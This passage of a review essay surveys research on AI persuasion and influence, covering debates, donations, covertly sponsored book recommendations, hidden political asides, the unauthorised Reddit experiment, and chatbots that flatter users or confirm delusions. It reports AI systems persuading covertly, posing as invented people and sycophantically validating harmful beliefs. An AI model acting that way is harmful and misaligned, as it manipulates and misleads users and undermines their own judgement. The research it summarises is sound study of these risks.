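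After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and used 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed each experiment separately, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

Restricting the AI made far more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in less than a second. The researchers therefore added an AI that had to match human message length and speed. It did about as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of uncertainty of less than two points either way. This AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the unrestricted one, so the original lead didn't come from longer conversations. But because the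 restriction changed speed and message length together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from how much information the AI can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. People who talked with the restricted AI also gave much lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood were lower too, but by only about half as much.

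The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. If 1.6 extra claims was a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made twelve. People may persuade more with each claim than an AI does, perhaps because they choose their claims better. The link between claims and persuasion is also a correlation across groups that differed in other ways. A long list of facts might persuade because one of them answers a person's doubt, or because its length suggests a strong case, and the data can't show which.

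If length alone accounts for part of the persuasion, the influence is harder to call rational, even when every message looks like an argument. Worryingly, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the same method could leave people better or worse informed depending on the model.

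### What remains after ten months

Participants might have moved the slider to please the researchers, or because they had just read a lot of text and couldn't think of a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore contacted participants from all four experiments in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three rated the policies again, most of them about ten months after taking part.

In the conversations researchers could follow up ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI conversations therefore had a real effect, since people are unlikely to remember for that long which answer a researcher wanted. But about 85% of the AI's initial effect had disappeared, so using the immediate figure to estimate how much an AI changes public opinion overstates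 the lasting effect of one conversation several times over.

It's hard to compare how quickly the effects fade, because the studies cover different topics and waited different lengths of time. Costello and colleagues still found their effect after two months, while Lin and colleagues found that a third of theirs remained after one. It's plausible that the effect of evidence against a specific conspiracy theory lasts longer than the effect of a case for a policy, because people don't spend the following months hearing the other side. No experiment has tested that directly with the same people and the same AI.

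Fading would also matter less if people had many such conversations and each one renewed the effect, but the effect might instead shrink as people got used to the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues don't determine which would happen, and they point out that it is hard to get a quarter of an hour of sustained attention from people who aren't being paid.

### Moral judgements and value priorities

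A change of opinion about a policy is fairly shallow. The two experiments on moral judgements and values mentioned earlier tested deeper changes, but their results seem at first to conflict, because one reported a change that lasted for weeks and the other a change that disappeared within minutes.

| | Teng and colleagues | *Deflecting the Value Compass* |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 young adults in Hong Kong, of whom 47 returned | 200 adults in the United States |
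| The chatbot's task | Secretly shift a moral judgement in a set direction | Help someone think about a dilemma without recommending anything |
| Length of conversation | Five minutes for each scenario | Up to ten minutes |
| Comparison | A chat about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs | A fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma |
| Measure | How immoral a particular act is, from 1 to 9 | How closely descriptions of people with different values fit oneself, from 1 to 6 |
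| Follow-up | After 14 to 16 days | After the next task, in the same session |
| Result at follow-up | Ratings still changed | No detectable difference |

The studies measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts each time, so participants could remember an argument about the manager who promoted a relative, or even the number they had given. *Deflecting the Value Compass* measured broad priorities, such as personal success compared with concern for others, and used new questions each time. Psychologists generally expect a person's overall ranking of such values to change slowly, over years, while the values uppermost in their mind can change with the situation.

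In a typical dilemma from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, someone had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. Participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, wrote their advice, and then filled in the questionnaire. Most of the shift towards personal interests came from higher ratings for personal advancement, and participants' concern for others hardly fell. All three models shifted people in the same direction, although none had been instructed to promote a value.

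The shift had disappeared by the end of the next dilemma, which participants handled without an AI. Even a shift that lasts a few minutes could matter, because people often consult a chatbot while they are making up their minds. But it isn't clear that the shift affected any decision. The advice people wrote picked up words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers didn't score whether it favoured taking the job. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and extra time to think may explain part of the difference.

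The two-week result from Teng and colleagues is less certain than the immediate one. To check whether high ratings were drifting back towards the middle on their own, they looked at acts that had also started with high ratings but that people hadn't discussed with the persuasive chatbot. During the five-minute conversation, only the ratings that the chatbot targeted moved, which is good evidence that it had an effect. But over the next two weeks, the untargeted high ratings fell too. The chatbot therefore probably caused only part of the lasting leniency. The evidence for lasting strictness comes from just 26 people, because the others had no ratings low enough for the chatbot to raise.

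The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, even when it had persuaded them to judge the act less harshly. This may be unsurprising, since its instructions concerned only the immorality ratings. Still, a change in someone's moral values should also affect their answers to other questions about the same act.

### Donations

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations instead of ratings. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus and keep the rest. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

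Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and talking to the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which suggests that facts alone don't explain its success.

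About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 bonus and the same choice. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. A fading effect matters less for actions than for beliefs, however, because an action can have lasting results after the persuasion wears off. The charity keeps the earlier donations, and a scammer needs to convince a victim only until the transfer goes through.

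The sum was small, and participants had only just received it. People are probably more careful with their own savings or with a monthly commitment, but the experiment can't show how much more. It does show that AI can change more than what people tick on a form.

### Sponsored books

Companies have a commercial reason to influence shoppers through chatbots. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an online bookshop with 5,495 real titles and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one, which they expected to receive. The software randomly marked one in five books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and treated sponsored books differently depending on the participant's group.

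Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of these guesses that were correct, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
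| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so neither the chat format alone nor putting the sponsored books first made much difference. The instruction to persuade did make a difference, and a company can add one to a chatbot in a sentence or two that its customers never see.

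Sponsored books sold best when the persuasive chatbots raised doubts about the other titles or described them blandly. Praise for the sponsored books was a weaker predictor of sales, and the chatbots gave it almost without exception. They rarely made things up. A chatbot can describe one thriller in 90 glowing words and its rivals in 20 dull ones without writing anything false, so this kind of steering is difficult to prove from any single sentence.

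Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive, because it had to give up some of its most effective techniques. It still led people to choose sponsored books far more often than the search page did, and only 15% of its users reported noticing any bias. A company that wanted to avoid complaints might accept the loss of persuasiveness.

The warning and the labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about ten points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. The comparison is also less certain because they tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. Even if the benefit is real, the protection is weak, because more than half of customers still chose the promoted product.

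Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the "Sponsored" label on the book but didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. A shopper who sees the label may still trust the chatbot like a knowledgeable friend. Giving people a reason to distrust the chatbot itself may reduce its influence more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased.

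It is less clear how much the participants cared about their choice. At the end, they could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, and Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But most people took the dollar, even though the books cost $7.40 on average, and someone who values a book at less than a dollar has little reason to resist a recommendation. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by about one point in the search group, so at least a few felt misled.

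The chatbot also chose its sponsored titles from books that already matched the customer's request. Steering a reader from one suitable thriller to another is much easier than selling them a pension they don't need. Customers have more reason to check advice about a pension, though they may be less able to judge it. Participants visited only once, so they had no chance to find out that they didn't like the books the chatbot recommended. A real customer who disliked several of them might stop listening to it.

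## How much influence appears in ordinary use?

Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed, usually for money, to discuss a subject the researchers chose. People who use a chatbot at home mostly want something else, such as a recipe or a working spreadsheet, and they soon become suspicious if it keeps changing the subject. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe this as a blatant version of something a company might do more discreetly, and they tested how much influence a discreet attempt would have.

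### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran it on two commercial models. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring a file describing their preferences so that the new one would feel familiar. They all spent four weeks getting used to it, earning small sums for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.

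The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot throughout, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

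The covert version relied on asides. If a bookkeeper who opposed basic income asked whether software would replace her, she might get a useful answer, followed by a sentence or two on how a basic income would protect people between jobs. The instruction allowed at most one aside per conversation, and none where it would seem forced. The researchers picked basic income to give the asides a good chance of changing people's views, because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about work, money or AI.

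| | Covert asides over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |
| Shift in views | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Movement towards the argued side on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Stronger impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

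The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point movement on the monthly payment could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no sign that one was building up.

### Why the asides had so little effect

The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to every participant's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share who had seen a mention, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

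Rarity can't account for the whole difference, though. If the instruction affected only the 60% of people it reached, the overall average shift of 0.034 standard deviations implies an average shift of about 0.057 among them. Some mentions of basic income didn't argue for the assigned side, so the researchers count only real arguments for it. The instruction raised the share of people who met such an argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 for each person reached, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If the unreached people would have reacted in the same way, reaching everybody would have doubled the overall result and left a fivefold gap.

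Part of that gap probably exists because a passing remark gives people much less to think about than a conversation devoted to the subject. Timing also matters, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas some participants had last seen an aside weeks earlier. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Among those who had done so in the seven days before the survey, it was 0.087. This looks like the fading in earlier experiments, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and the subgroups depend on what people happened to talk about. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36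 would have lasted.

People who encountered more arguments weren't persuaded more either. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to make its case. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 in the third with the fewest, but the instruction had no more effect on them. Even the top third averaged only about two asides in eight weeks, so this is a weak test of what would happen if a chatbot returned to a subject every day.

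A company could try harder to persuade its users, but more of them would notice. Even the asides made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still trusted it as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. However, everyone earned four dollars for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so annoyed users had a reason to stay. A company might lose more business through covert persuasion if nobody were paid to use its service.

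Effects could be larger than the experiment found. Participants had agreed beforehand that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them wary, and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. But opinions on basic income were easy to shift, and the researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides.

### When the conversation is about the subject

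The effect was clearer in an earlier test on the same platform. During the third week of the familiarisation period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction told the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give both sides equal weight. If participants turned on web search, the one-sided version was told to word its queries to find favourable studies.

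People who used the one-sided chatbot moved 0.17 standard deviations further towards its position than those who used the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Beliefs about harm changed most. Eight weeks after the first survey, people's agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower. A chatbot that mentions only the reassuring studies can give its user a wrong idea of what scientists think, even if every study is genuine.

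The chatbot concealed its aim in both tests, so secrecy alone can't explain why the asides had so little effect. In the social media test, people were already talking about the subject, and the chatbot could make a full case and answer their doubts. But they were discussing it because the researchers paid them to, and most wouldn't have raised it that week otherwise.

People don't often raise politics. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Only 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

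### A secret experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite strangers to argue them out of it, and can give an award to any comment that changes their mind. Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on the forum without telling anyone there. Over several months, their accounts posted more than a thousand AI-written comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

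Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes the researchers' draft, which reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, judging by the awards they received. The draft also noted that users never raised the possibility that AI had written them. This experiment is much closer to real life than a paid survey, but the forum is unusual because its members have asked to hear opposing views. The human comments came from anyone who chose to reply, which is a much lower standard than the champion debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

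Some of the persuasion may also have come from lies about who was writing. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Some readers may have changed their minds because of these invented experiences, so the awards can't show how persuasive the arguments would have been on their own.

The forum's members had not consented to the experiment, and its rules forbid AI-generated comments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers admit breaking the rules and apologise. They argue that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado,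 called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Others worried about the forum, which works only if members believe they are arguing with other people.

A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions weren't legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers didn't follow the recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews. It had also told the forum's moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the findings never went through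 the checks that come with publication.

Their claim that secrecy was necessary is only partly right. People do behave differently if they know which comments come from an AI system. But Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week covert experiment with people who had agreed to take part and knew that they might see persuasive material, but not its topic. The moderators also told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand.

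### Where are the effects outside the laboratory?

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found very little AI persuasion in the American midterm elections or in foreign propaganda, which might be surprising if AI can out-argue champion debaters. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which amounts to 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters targeted.

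Tadepalli also points to the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost badly. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda operations that used its models covered five, and none reached much of a real audience. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

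The election results are the weakest part of this case. An AI-generated advert can't answer a viewer's objection, so we can learn little from its failure about persuasion in conversation. The results also don't show how Republicans would have done without the adverts. A one-point shift, about the size of the covert effect in the basic income experiment, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error. The propaganda evidence is incomplete because OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and a successful one might look like many people who happen to agree. The reply rate to the text messages is more informative because laboratory experiments skip the step of getting people to reply.

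Simon (2026) also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning. Both figures include the cost of reaching people. A model can write a message for a fraction of a cent, so if producing arguments were the main expense, the saving would be far larger than about a quarter to a half.

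The best reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that popular chatbots already have people's attention. A campaign has to interrupt people, whereas more than a billion people choose to open a chatbot. The basic income experiment partly counters this argument because users who talked to the chatbot every week still gave it few chances to bring up politics. But the social media test shows that getting attention is no longer an obstacle once the conversation turns to the relevant subject.

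*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, raises the opposite possibility, that experiments understate what AI could do. Linch points out that ethical rules stop most researchers from letting a model lie. In a test by OpenAI, paid raters placed arguments by its model GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView. The accounts in the Zurich trial used the same model and reached the 98th percentile on the forum itself. Those accounts lied, which Linch sees as a reason to take the trial seriously, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will presumably lie too.

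The point about scammers and propagandists is fair, but the two percentiles don't show how much the lies helped. OpenAI's raters judged argument quality, while forum members decided whether they had changed their minds, and the AI was compared with different people in each case. Whatever the doubts about these experiments, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world. The essay places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and influencing large groups.

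Tadepalli and Simon currently have the stronger argument about unsolicited political messages. Their case is weaker on subjects that people bring to a chatbot themselves. Few people ask a chatbot how to vote, but some ask whether to leave their partner and send it every message the partner has written.

### Users who hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations of this kind have disempowerment potential, meaning they could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own value judgements or decisions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised them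 so the researchers didn't have to read users' private messages.

| What the grading found | How often |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% of all conversations, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 of all conversations |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
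| The same, in conversations about health and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe potential to replace value judgements or decisions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If there were a hundred million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day.

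The 8% figure for relationships probably consists mostly of moderate cases, so it is less alarming than it sounds. A conversation can count as moderate if the user keeps asking "what should I do" about important decisions, or asks whether they are a good person. People often ask their family the same questions. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user might trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

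Conversations about relationships show how someone can gradually hand over a decision to an AI. In one group of these, the AI wrote complete romantic messages for users, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users sent them more or less unchanged and came back for the next one, sometimes more than a hundred times in a single conversation. Even if the messages are good, the recipient is getting to know someone who didn't write them.

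Signs of actual harm were rarer than conversations with severe potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message they later regretted. These signs were more common among users who treated the AI as an authority or had become attached to it. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who falls out with her brother over an AI-written message may never tell the chatbot. The researchers found no sign of harm to value judgements, but such harm would be hard to spot in a transcript.

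### How reliable are these rates?

The figures cover one product during one week. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users, and Anthropic has released newer models since. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked about a break-up asked again every day that week, or also talked it over with friends.

Using an AI system as the judge makes the figures for rare categories less reliable than those for common ones. When the researchers compared its grades with people's, over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case that the model marks as severe still counts as agreement. If the model wrongly gave the top grade to one harmless conversation in 3,000, that would add about 0.033 percentage points to the rate, nearly half of the reported 0.076%.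 The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which pushes the estimate down. The ranking of subjects is more reliable than any single percentage, because errors of this kind can't easily explain a difference between about 8% and less than 1%.

There is also no comparable set of graded conversations between friends, who may well call someone a narcissist after hearing only one side of a quarrel. The rates therefore can't show whether people get worse guidance from Claude than they would have found elsewhere.

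### Chatbots and delusions

In one group of conversations in the analysis, users believed that others were conspiring against them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, the AI treated technical glitches, workplace encounters and coincidences as proof of surveillance by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies. Summaries of these conversations, paraphrased to protect users' privacy, describe replies full of words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took each answer as evidence, and returned describing a larger conspiracy. In another group, the AI agreed that users were prophets, chosen ones or God, and didn't suggest that they see a professional.

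Sharma and colleagues found that conversations most often distorted users' beliefs through flattering agreement with what they already thought, and that outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations became more extreme as they went on. Costello and colleagues had weakened conspiracy beliefs using a chatbot that could respond to each person's specific reasons, but it was instructed to argue against the belief. Without such instructions, a chatbot that tends to agree can use the same ability to find support for each new suspicion.

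Some users acted on what they had come to believe. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most of them expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs.

Transcripts can't settle whether chatbots can make people ill. Sharma and colleagues cite 2025 work by Østergaard and colleagues that links long conversations with AI to delusional beliefs and later harm. This link could arise because a chatbot starts a delusion in a healthy person, strengthens one in somebody who is already becoming unwell, or is just where a person writes down a delusion that would have developed anyway. The transcripts fit the second explanation best, since users typically arrived with a suspicion that then grew, but they contain no diagnosis and no record of the person's life before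 the conversation. To separate these explanations, clinicians would need to know when the symptoms began and what else was going on, such as drug use or weeks of poor sleep, and to compare patients with similar people who don't use chatbots.

Reinforcing delusions would be serious even if chatbots never started them. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" still has some doubt about the delusion, and a relative or doctor could build on that doubt. A chatbot that answers "you're not crazy" may remove it before anyone else hears about it.

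### Users often like these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied their grading to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general, and this held across subjects. The ratings can't show whether users would have preferred a more careful answer, because users never saw one. But people evidently don't find such conversations unpleasant, at least at the time.

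Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. This happened even within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. The rise came around the time Anthropic released two new models, but it was too gradual for the release to be the only cause. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Or perhaps the models made fewer simple mistakes, so users complained about them less and personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

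Ratings fell only when users realised that something had gone wrong. Conversations in which people regretted what they had done or decided got far fewer thumbs up than average, while those in which people had adopted a distorted belief got more than average. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore notice messages that users regretted sending but miss most of the distorted beliefs.

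## How do AI systems affect people's relationships?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually gives it only one side of the story. A friend might know the other person or remember that something similar happened last year. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, take the user's side. Some of the test cases were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In each post, the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

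People answering more general requests for advice endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. For a third set of cases, statements about lying, faking a signature and other harmful acts, the models' endorsement rate was 47%. Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. That figure appears to be in percentage points, because the forum's endorsement rate for the 2,000 posts was zero by design. The rates exclude replies that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set.

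Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or disapproved. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse their actions or disapprove. Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right. The table shows how ratings after agreement differed from ratings after disapproval.

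| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The 10% drop in the live chat is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason.

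These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Someone who has just been told off may apologise more readily than they would unprompted. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and someone who wasn't at fault may have good reason not to apologise. The imagined dilemmas avoid that problem, but people probably care less about an imagined quarrel than a real one.

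Participants rated the replies that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. That preference is one reason training on people's ratings can make a model sycophantic.

### Three weeks of agreement

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a chatbot that agreed with them or one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They then imagined raising the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

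In the next experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot talked to it every other day about topics like their relationships, careers and habits. By the end, those with the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they didn't spend less time with other people.

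Ibrahim and colleagues think that people compare their conversations with the chatbot to their conversations with other people. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeing group the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to lower satisfaction. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing chatbot didn't make users blame the person they complained about more than a neutral conversation did, which counts against another possible explanation, that the chatbot turned users against those people. The result is also a reason to suspect that disapproval accounts for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured, although blaming someone else isn't quite the opposite of admitting fault.

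The drop in satisfaction was small, at a fifth of a point, and the researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The comparison group used a neutral chatbot, so the result doesn't show that the agreeing chatbot left anyone less satisfied than they would have been without AI. The result about effort comes from one conversation and could fade or grow with use.

People may choose a chatbot that agrees with them even after trying others. When 500 people each had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the one that agreed with them. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the chatbot that challenged them more often said it gave the most objective advice.

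### How people become attached to a chatbot

People become attached to general-purpose chatbots as well as to apps designed for attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 British adults. Over the previous year, a third of them had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support, and 4% did so daily. Most of those who had used AI in these ways used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analyses a survey of 467 people who talk to AI socially, and three-quarters of the companions they named were also general-purpose chatbots.

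Psychologists first used the idea of attachment to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. People who are attached to someone stay close to them, are distressed by separation, turn to them for comfort, and gain the confidence to explore. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, finds signs of all four in users of AI companions, with the weakest evidence for confidence to explore. Staying close is easy because the companions are always available. In one set of interviews, users of the companion app Replika said they talked to it at lunch or before bed, and some kept it open while they worked. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

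AI companions rarely judge their users, which makes them easier to confide in. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with an AI, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. One woman said that Replika kept records and adapted to her, and that she came to care about it as "more than a tool". Another felt that her companion cared when it suddenly mentioned a small detail from days before.

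Experiments give less support to the idea that memory matters. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could use their earlier conversations, which made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by their chatbot even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Memory may matter more in a year-long romance, or people may notice the occasional detail a chatbot remembers and forget how often it misses one.

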